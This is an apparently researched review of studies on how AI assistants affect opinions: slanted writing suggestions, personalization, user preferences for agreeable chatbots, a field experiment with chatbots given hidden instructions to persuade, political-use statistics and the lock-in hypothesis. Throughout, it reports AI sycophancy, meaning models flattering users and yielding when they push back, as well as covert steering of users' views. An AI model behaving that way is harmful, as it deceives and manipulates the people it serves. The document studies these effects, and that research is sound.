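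The suggestions also had more effect than reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by contrast, debating a chatbot changed people's ratings no more than a fixed statement did. Writing alongside an assistant may therefore influence people in a way that arguing with one does not.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of unaided writers did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. This is some evidence against the theory that users discount an assistant's slant when they expect it. But a general warning doesn't include the size of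 the slant or the missing arguments, so people may not know how much to discount.

Researchers haven't established why the suggestions change attitudes. In the 2023 study, posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, which doesn't look like gradual persuasion. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to match. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people may also stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones the assistant offers. The suggestions would then influence what people think about, which could explain why even those who rejected every suggestion changed their attitudes.

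Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. These experiments support a shift in the average view, at least for a short time after writing, but they don't show that opponents drew closer together. In the 2023 study, people who probably already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. If their attitudes also moved more, a one-sided assistant could widen the gap between the camps while shifting the average. The researchers made these assistants much more one-sided than ordinary ones, so the results are better evidence of what a company could do with a slanted tool than of what current tools are doing.

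### Whether personalized tools keep writing varied

If shared tools make writing more alike, personalized ones might prevent it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model. When everyone uses the same unchanging assistant, each writer's style settles at a weighted average of their preferred style and the assistant's, much as opinions do in the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues use. The stronger the pressure to conform, the more weight the assistant's style gets. If each writer instead has a personal assistant that learns partly from that writer's own text, styles can remain distinct indefinitely. Writers in the model may also conform more than is good for everyone, because they ignore the value of their distinctiveness to others. The model covers only style and assumes that a personal assistant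 can learn its user's style.

Tests with real writing suggest that assistants learn style only partly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples from each of more than 400 writers and asked them to imitate each one. The models came close in news and email but struggled with blogs and forums, where style is more informal. Asking an assistant to keep one's own voice doesn't work well either. When Malik and Awan told their assistant to preserve the author's voice, it kept more of the word and letter patterns that a simpler recognition program uses, but it still removed most of the signal used by the program behind the figures above.

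In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had 331 participants write a marketing campaign for an invented company selling lab-grown meat, with an assistant that was generic, partly personalized or fully personalized. The fully personalized assistant had a psychological profile of the user and a summary of an interview about their experience and working style. The researchers scored each campaign by how much it differed from the average one.

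Full personalization improved the campaigns' quality but didn't make them more distinctive overall. Their distinctiveness scores averaged 52.3, compared with 53.7 for the generic assistant and 56.5 for the partly personalized one. Campaigns that the AI wrote alone scored only 31.8, so human involvement affected distinctiveness far more than personalization did.

Kelley and colleagues argue that personalization counters homogenization because it made campaigns more distinctive among the best third. This is weak evidence because personalization also affected which campaigns reached the best third, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. Average distinctiveness across all campaigns was also nearly the same with and without personalization, so any gain among the best campaigns must have come with a loss among the others.

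None of these tests measured whether personalized tools keep opinions varied. A tool could copy the owner's blunt phrasing and still supply the same arguments against the congestion charge that every other opponent gets. If it also stored the owner's views and produced arguments for them, the two residents' letters would stay on opposite sides. But that would be mirroring, and the British study suggests that the owner's letter would sound more extreme than the owner's actual views.

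## Which assistants, personas and settings people choose

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned each person a chatbot or writing tool. In everyday life, people choose their own, so an assistant's effect on the public depends on both how many people use it and how it affects each of them.

Suppose an assistant's default version moves each user 2 points toward the other side, while a persona that agrees with everything moves each user 10 points away. If 3% of users on each side choose the persona, the average user still moves 1.6 points toward the other side. The gap between the sides stops shrinking only when about 17% choose it. A less popular persona could still strongly affect the few who use it, especially if they already held the strongest views.

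### Settings and companions

There is little public data on how many people change their settings. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, which covers messages from September 2026, breaks down use by topic and by whether people want something done, want information or are expressing themselves. Neither breakdown shows how many people use memory, write custom instructions or pick the Cynical personality over the default one.

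If most people leave the settings alone, the typical user has the default personality and, in many cases, memory turned on by default. Because memory can tailor answers to each user, people who keep the default settings may still get different answers from one another.

There are better figures for companion apps. Use of Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters, gives a rough idea of how many people seek out a persona. The table shows the percentage of American adults who ever use each chatbot, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

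| Chatbot | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 44 | 61 | 19 |
| Gemini | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Copilot | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Grok | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Character.ai | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The 3% of adults who use Character.ai make up about 6% of chatbot users, well below the 17% in the example. But the survey excludes teenagers, and people can also ask ChatGPT or any other assistant to play a character.

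### Political sorting among assistants

If conservatives used one assistant and liberals another, each side's views could gather around a different centre even if neither assistant adapted to its users. Pew's figures suggest that this could have only a limited effect in the United States at present, whatever each party's supporters prefer, because most chatbot users use ChatGPT. eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 49% of adults in the same survey use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, and only about 5% of adults use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Since 8% of adults use Grok, at least 3% must use both Grok and ChatGPT.

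To see what the limit implies, suppose there are two equally large camps, with liberals averaging 30 and conservatives 70 on a scale from left to right. In each camp, 49% use an assistant, which moves them a fifth of the way towards a centre at 45. The gap between the camps falls from 40 to 36.1. Now suppose that every Grok user is a conservative who uses no other assistant, and that Grok's centre is at 60. Grok's users then make up 16% of conservatives, and the gap falls to 36.6. Even if Grok's centre were at 90, much further right than the *Financial Times* analysis suggests, the gap would still fall, to 37.5.

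So sorting on the present scale could weaken convergence a little but probably not reverse it. Burn-Murdoch's simulations, which allowed for such sorting, support this. The main weakness of both calculations is their assumed weight for the assistant's answer. Pew's question also counts anyone who ever uses a chatbot, so if many people use ChatGPT for recipes but ask Grok about politics, sorting matters more than these percentages suggest.

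The bigger divide at present is between people who use assistants and people who don't. Americans under 30 are about three times as likely to use ChatGPT as those aged 65 and over, so even a single shared default could push the generations apart. Suppose average support for a congestion charge is 60 among young people and 40 among older people, and ChatGPT moves its users a fifth of the way towards 80. At the rates of use Pew reports, the gap would grow from 20 to 20.9. If 40% of both groups used ChatGPT, it would shrink to 18.4.

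### Agreement compared with challenge

Sorting could grow if people seek out assistants that share their views, and experiments suggest that people like such assistants better. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports political experiments in which participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. In Cheng and colleagues' studies of personal quarrels, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford (2026) reports that users in the published version of the study also preferred the agreeable AI.

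Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, compared the appeal of shared opinions and shared personality. They had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech, with a version of GPT-5. The model argued for or against the proposal regardless of the participant's view, and behaved like either an extrovert or an introvert.

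Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm, persuasive and satisfying. The effects were modest. When the model's side matched the participant's opinion one standard deviation more closely, trust was about 0.22 standard deviations higher and satisfaction about 0.16 higher. Matching the participant's personality brought no such benefit, and introverts liked the introverted model less than extroverts did. Companies present personas mainly as changes of style, but users would probably trust a persona more if it also shared their opinions than if it only copied their manner.

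Participants found models more persuasive when the models agreed with them, but models that disagreed changed their opinions more. Someone who chooses an assistant by how convincing it seems could therefore end up with one that leaves their views mostly unchanged.

These preferences are for agreement over opposition, but leading assistants don't oppose their users by default. People more often choose between degrees of agreement, and the evidence about which degree they prefer is less clear.

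### How much agreement people want

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In the study, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, which were unlabeled and came in random order. Asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The study's test statistic implies that the other two drew about 25% and 20%.

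People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity. Novelty doesn't seem to explain the preference for sycophancy, because participants in a three-week trial by the same researchers kept finding the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one.

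But the neutral version was plainer than an ordinary assistant, because a second step removed any validating language from its answers before participants saw them. The result shows that many people prefer a lot of validation to almost none, but not that they want more than ChatGPT already gives them.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post written with AI help, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages.

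People liked the default chatbot about as much as the one told to validate them, enjoyed the conversation about as much and put in about as much thought. The study averaged fewer than 150 people per chatbot, so it could have missed small differences. Still, if the default already pleases people about as much, a company has little to gain by adding more validation.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested this more directly. After each chat, participants rated on five-point scales how useful the chatbot was and how much they enjoyed the conversation. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and the researchers acted on one of these answers for 1% of participants. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not that some had instructions to be more sycophantic.

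Extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points and enjoyment ratings by 0.03. It also made people 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again (the average was 65%). That last difference was only marginally significant, so it is safer to conclude that extra sycophancy didn't increase demand than that people disliked it. The underlying model had a larger effect, as people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

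These findings are compatible with people preferring agreement to challenge. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations favoured the user's side. If people are happiest when about 60% do, they would choose the ordinary chatbot over one that mostly argued against them, but would gain nothing from the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level people like best.

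That level probably depends on the topic. In most of the 30 decisions, bad encouragement could cost participants real money. They were also more likely to want the chatbot's help with tasks that were complex or had a right answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones, which suggests they were mostly looking for information. If anything, they asked for help on the tasks where it brought people's choices closer together.

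A person in the middle of a divorce may want something different, and people often bring such problems to AI. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44.1% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* doesn't show whether these users would want more sycophancy than they get now.

### What companies offer

To survey the market, Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. They sent each model the standard opening message for every task, once for each leaning, and used a Claude model to count the considerations for and against the user's side. All 102 models gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, but 73.5% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

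The models haven't become more one-sided since 2024. The share of supporting considerations has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either. Results for three models differed by only a few points between their lowest and highest reasoning settings, in no consistent direction.

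This is good evidence against a steady race toward flattery, at least in opening replies about economic decisions. Two details of the method make the trend less certain. In about 27% of cases the rater found no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which could hide some differences between models. They also had to switch to a newer Claude model to rate models added after April 2026, so the new rater could account for part of any recent change.

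The survey gave every model the same system prompt and used only first replies, so it doesn't capture the effects of companies' own instructions, stored memories or long arguments. Models can differ far more under pressure than in their opening replies, as they did in the debates run by Nogueira and colleagues.

### Whether competition could change this

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it brings users back. Conlon and Schwardmann find no sign that market forces are pushing companies to increase it. Both could be right if people dislike being challenged but don't reward extra flattery, since competition would then keep sycophancy roughly where it is. The reaction to the GPT-4o update in 2025 also suggests that a company can make an assistant too sycophantic, even if its early testers like the result.

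Stability is reassuring only if the present level does little harm, which seems true of the economic decisions but doubtful for personal quarrels.

Reducing sycophancy may be technically easy. Lee describes a Georgia Tech study that ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. When told not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, the models affirmed delusions in 73.8% fewer replies. No real users took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep using such an assistant. The preference experiments suggest that many would switch to another if they felt challenged.

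Personalization could upset this balance by letting a company offer each user a different level of agreement. In the experiment with three versions, 45% of people didn't choose the sycophantic one. A company can satisfy both groups with adjustable personalities but not with a single default. If the people with the firmest political views also had the strongest preference for agreement, these options could increase division even if the average level of sycophancy stayed the same.

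Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles probably won't protect users enough, since most people chose sycophancy even after trying the alternatives. That is persuasive for unlabelled chatbots, but the labels in real menus might affect what people choose. Some might pick a personality called Candid because they like to think of themselves as open to criticism, though they might not keep it for long.

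Companies could also compete by offering assistants that take sides. In the British experiment, the models arguing for and against the proposals earned similar satisfaction ratings overall, because each pleased the people who agreed with it and disappointed the rest. A company that wants everyone as a customer therefore has reason to avoid an openly partisan default, but also to mirror each user's views. A smaller company may gain more by appealing to one side.

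Partisan assistants would need to become much more popular than Grok is now to outweigh a shared default. In the earlier example, if liberals stayed with the assistant centred at 45, almost nine in ten conservative chatbot users would have to use one centred at 90 before the gap between the camps stopped shrinking. If liberals also had a partisan assistant, centred at 10, the gap would stop shrinking when only half the users on each side used their side's partisan assistant.

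## Studies of everyday use over time

Participants in an experiment on gun control discuss that subject, but at home the same people may ask an assistant about a rash, a spreadsheet and dinner, and not mention guns all year. An assistant's effect on public opinion therefore depends on how often people discuss a subject with it, as well as on how those conversations affect their views.

### Eight weeks with an assistant that argued back

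Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a field experiment that measured both. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

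One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about jobs or money.

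The hidden arguments moved attitudes toward the opposite view by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). Velez and colleagues treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. The open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden arguments by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

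Even the figure of 0.034 is barely distinguishable from zero, since its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no clear sign that one was building up.

Because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, it would bring opponents closer together if it persuaded them. Attitudes moved by 0.057 standard deviations among people who had opposed basic income and by 0.022 among those who had supported it, so the gap narrowed by about 0.08. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a three-minute chat with an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.216. The subjects were different, and that study measured people's choices immediately, but the contrast suggests that a single-conversation experiment finds a larger effect because it ensures that the conversation takes place.

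### Reach and strength

Forty percent of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instructions never encountered basic income in a conversation. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested economic topics and an economic news story to every participant's home screen. At the earlier pace, the chatbot would have needed another 11 weeks to reach 60% of the group.

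The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If everyone had 80 conversations and the chance was the same in each, only about 6% of people would never have had the subject come up. The actual figure was 40%, so most of the conversations in which it came up were probably with a limited number of people who often talked about work and money. A subject's share of all conversations is therefore a poor guide to how many users ever discuss it.

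The effect on the whole group is the share of people the argument reached, multiplied by its average effect on them:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034

The first number is the increase in the share of people whose chatbot argued the assigned side in at least one conversation, compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot. It is below 60% because it counts only arguments for that side, not every mention of the subject. The researchers calculated the second number by dividing the overall effect by 0.51, assuming that the instructions had no effect on people who never received the argument.

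Limited reach alone would have roughly halved the effect, from 0.36 to about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). What people did receive was also weaker, which reduced the effect by a further factor of about five. In a typical conversation with a hidden argument, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect of the hidden arguments may be weaker partly because it faded over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many participants had last encountered a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect of an open conversation. With a seven-day window, the estimate fell to 0.087. These people weren't a random sample,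 so the pattern is only suggestive.

More exposure didn't produce a larger effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes didn't change more. This is some evidence against the concern that repetition steadily shifts people's views, although two brief mentions in eight weeks is very little repetition.

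The chatbot could persuade people when the subject was certain to come up. During the first four weeks, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot that had similar instructions to present social media favourably, and paid everyone to discuss social media with it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

### Steering, sycophancy and defaults

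Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. Their experiment supports this for a change in instructions aimed at one issue, but sycophancy and shared defaults work differently.

An assistant that agrees with its users doesn't need to bring up a subject, because the user has already done so by giving an opinion. It is also less likely to arouse suspicion. People whose chatbot had hidden instructions rated it as somewhat more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues expect this reaction to deter companies from giving chatbots such instructions. It probably wouldn't deter sycophancy, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased.

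A shared default affects many subjects at once, so someone who never mentions basic income still gets the assistant's usual framing of rent control, school discipline and policing. Each effect could be as small as the one in this experiment, but a study that measures a single attitude can't show whether many small shifts add up to a different outlook. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a company that started pushing its answers leftward or rightward across many topics. Auditors looking for such a change would miss a default that had been there from the start.

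All three groups also used an assistant throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of changing an assistant's instructions but can't show how people's views would have developed without an assistant.

### How often people discuss politics with an assistant

The best public data on political use of AI assistants come from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

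The broad category includes academic research on policy and help with government services, so not all of it involved people's opinions. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, conversations mainly about politics and public records, and found that they made up about half a percent of American use in April and May. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Explanations can also influence people through the choice of facts, as the experiments with one-sided facts showed.

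These shares rise when people vote. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was about ten times as high as in late September. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, it was just over 1%, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), though that figure covers a longer period and includes business use.

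Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when it came to judicial races and ballot measures. A referendum on the congestion charge would be a ballot measure. Voters often know little about these measures, so an assistant can influence them more than in a presidential race. They also ask shortly before voting, which leaves little time for any effect to fade. An annual average could therefore greatly understate an assistant's influence on a local referendum.

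It is unclear how far these figures apply to other assistants. Far fewer Americans use Claude than ChatGPT, and people who choose Claude may use it for different things. On the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, even though participants were paid to have many conversations a week.

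### Personal advice as a source of values

People may encounter an assistant's values more often when they ask what to do in their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked for this kind of guidance in about 6% of conversations in March and April. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The remaining quarter covered law, parenting, personal development, ethics and spirituality, so explicit requests for moral guidance made up less than 1.5% of all conversations.

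Many other questions involve values implicitly. For example, whether to move away from an ageing parent is a question about duty as well as property prices. The table compares this kind of use with political use. The figures for relationships and sycophancy come from multiplying Anthropic's percentages, and the political figures cover only the United States.

| Kind of conversation | Share of Claude conversations | Period in 2026 |
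| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | Late September |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Late September |
| Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% | Late September |
| Personal guidance | about 6% | March and April |
| Guidance about relationships | about 0.7% | March and April |
| Guidance with a sycophantic reply | about 0.5% | March and April |

Outside election season, people ask Claude about their relationships somewhat more often than they discuss elections with it. In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025, 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week.

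Anthropic classed 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and people pushed back most often about relationships. This fits the tests with simulated users, in which several models gave in when users argued with them.

These rates are lower than in many audits, but the audits used harder cases. Jain and colleagues, for example, tested conflicts in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. In ordinary conversations, some users who want support deserve it. Another version of Claude did the grading, and Anthropic checked only a small number of its judgments by hand.

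Sycophancy rates can also change quickly. Anthropic used its findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems. In a test that began with real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that other training changes could explain some of the improvement.

Transcripts don't show what users did next, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals.

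### Five days with a personalized assistant

In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) measured how such conversations affect people. They asked 992 participants to talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept no information between sessions, the second had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

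How competent or useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mostly with repeated use rather than with personalization. Personalization did affect how people shared information about themselves and how they sought and received advice, and these effects differed between the version with memory and the version with a profile. Akbulut and colleagues also found that getting advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to ask other people for advice.

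The small role of personalization in these impressions is consistent with an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe. In that trial, giving a chatbot access to past conversations didn't make it more likeable or engaging, or affect users' social and emotional health, but it did make users see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool.

Neither result rules out small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group so they could reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. Most effects of ordinary chatbots in this field are smaller than that. The tested chatbots may also have been unusually restrained. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this.

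The study didn't measure moral or political opinions, so it bears only indirectly on whether people's views converge. It is still relevant because what people tell an assistant determines what it can later mirror. If an assistant's memory changes how much people reveal about a quarrel, it could also change the advice they get weeks later, and a five-day study would miss that effect.

### The lock-in hypothesis

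Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that assistants could, over time, trap a whole population in a false belief. A model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users with added authority, and then learns from those users again.

In their mathematical model, many users are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how much traffic the congestion charge would remove. Each user keeps collecting evidence, tells the assistant their current belief and hears the assistant's summary of everyone's beliefs. Their mistake is to treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the assistant. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs fail to settle on the truth if

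number of users × a × b > 1

where a is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief and b is the weight each user gives to the assistant's.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the assistant counts each user's confidence at a tenth of its strength but adds up all 100, so it becomes ten times as confident as any one user. Each user then counts the assistant's confidence at a tenth of its strength, and so gets back exactly as much confidence as they put in. If either weight is any higher, the returning confidence grows with each round until it outweighs the new evidence, and everyone becomes certain of the same wrong figure.

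With millions of users, even tiny weights would cross this threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking would work against lock-in, as would anything a model learns from sources other than people's opinions.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization wouldn't solve the problem, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests the small ones are harder to create, because with a single user, a × b has to exceed 1 by itself. If the user gives the assistant's view half weight, the assistant would have to treat the user's opinion as more than twice as reliable as the user does. An extremely sycophantic assistant might do that, and its users would then get locked into different errors instead of a shared one.

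Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also studied. It covers about a year of use by 167,062 people. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general subjects to specific ones. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

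Overall, the diversity of these concepts fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among people talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers then examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models, and on their main measure the trend turned downward at all three. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. After updates, these users' concepts became less diverse on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

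Most other influences change gradually, so if a trend changes suddenly on the date of an update, the update is probably the cause. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If it is better at some tasks and worse at others, people may use it for different things without changing what they believe. Following the same users over time helps to rule out a change in who was using the site, but not a change in their tasks.

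The measure also captures what people talk about, which can differ from what they think. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate could raise the same concepts. If an election made everyone discuss the same three issues, measured diversity would fall even if their opinions moved further apart. The data don't show that the newer versions had learned from users whose beliefs had already changed, which would distinguish lock-in from ordinary influence.

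Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. WildChat is also an imperfect sample. Anthropic compared it with Claude's traffic and found that it leans toward casual and creative use. The data justify testing the hypothesis properly, but they don't show that assistants have narrowed anyone's beliefs.

### Changes across a whole population

Researchers can look for change more directly in language, because they can compare speech and text from before and after 2022. Yakura and colleagues (2024), cited by Qiu and colleagues, found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that an assistant's word choices can spread into people's speech, though some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write.

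A writer can pick up words like "delve" from an assistant without changing any opinions. Anthropic describes a study of Claude conversations by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab in which people usually adapted the output. They edited more than participants in the British writing experiment did, perhaps because people take more care over their own work than over a survey task.

None of these studies measures whether a population's opinions became more or less spread out after people adopted assistants. Opinion surveys from before and after 2022 could provide the data, but the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a conversation with an assistant narrows the gap between Democrats and Republicans on an issue by 0.216 standard deviations, as in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. If half of all adults use assistants and a tenth of those users discuss the issue with one, the national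 gap would shrink by about 0.01 standard deviations. With 1,000 people from each party in each of two surveys, a change would have to exceed about 0.12 standard deviations to stand out from sampling error. Wars, elections and recessions could easily move opinion by more than that between the surveys.

The people using assistants are also changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in almost every country, people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier. A comparison of users' opinions in 2024 and 2026 would therefore partly compare different people. Following the same people would avoid this, but those who start using an assistant early may already differ from those who start later.

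Randomized experiments would be more informative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run them, or that outside researchers could build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers during normal use. Some participants could get more sycophantic answers on every subject they raised, while others got answers closer to the shared default. Repeated surveys could then show which group's opinions spread out. Usage data alone can't answer this question. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations each, but they saw only categories and percentages, to protect users' privacy, and had no record of what anyone believed before or after.
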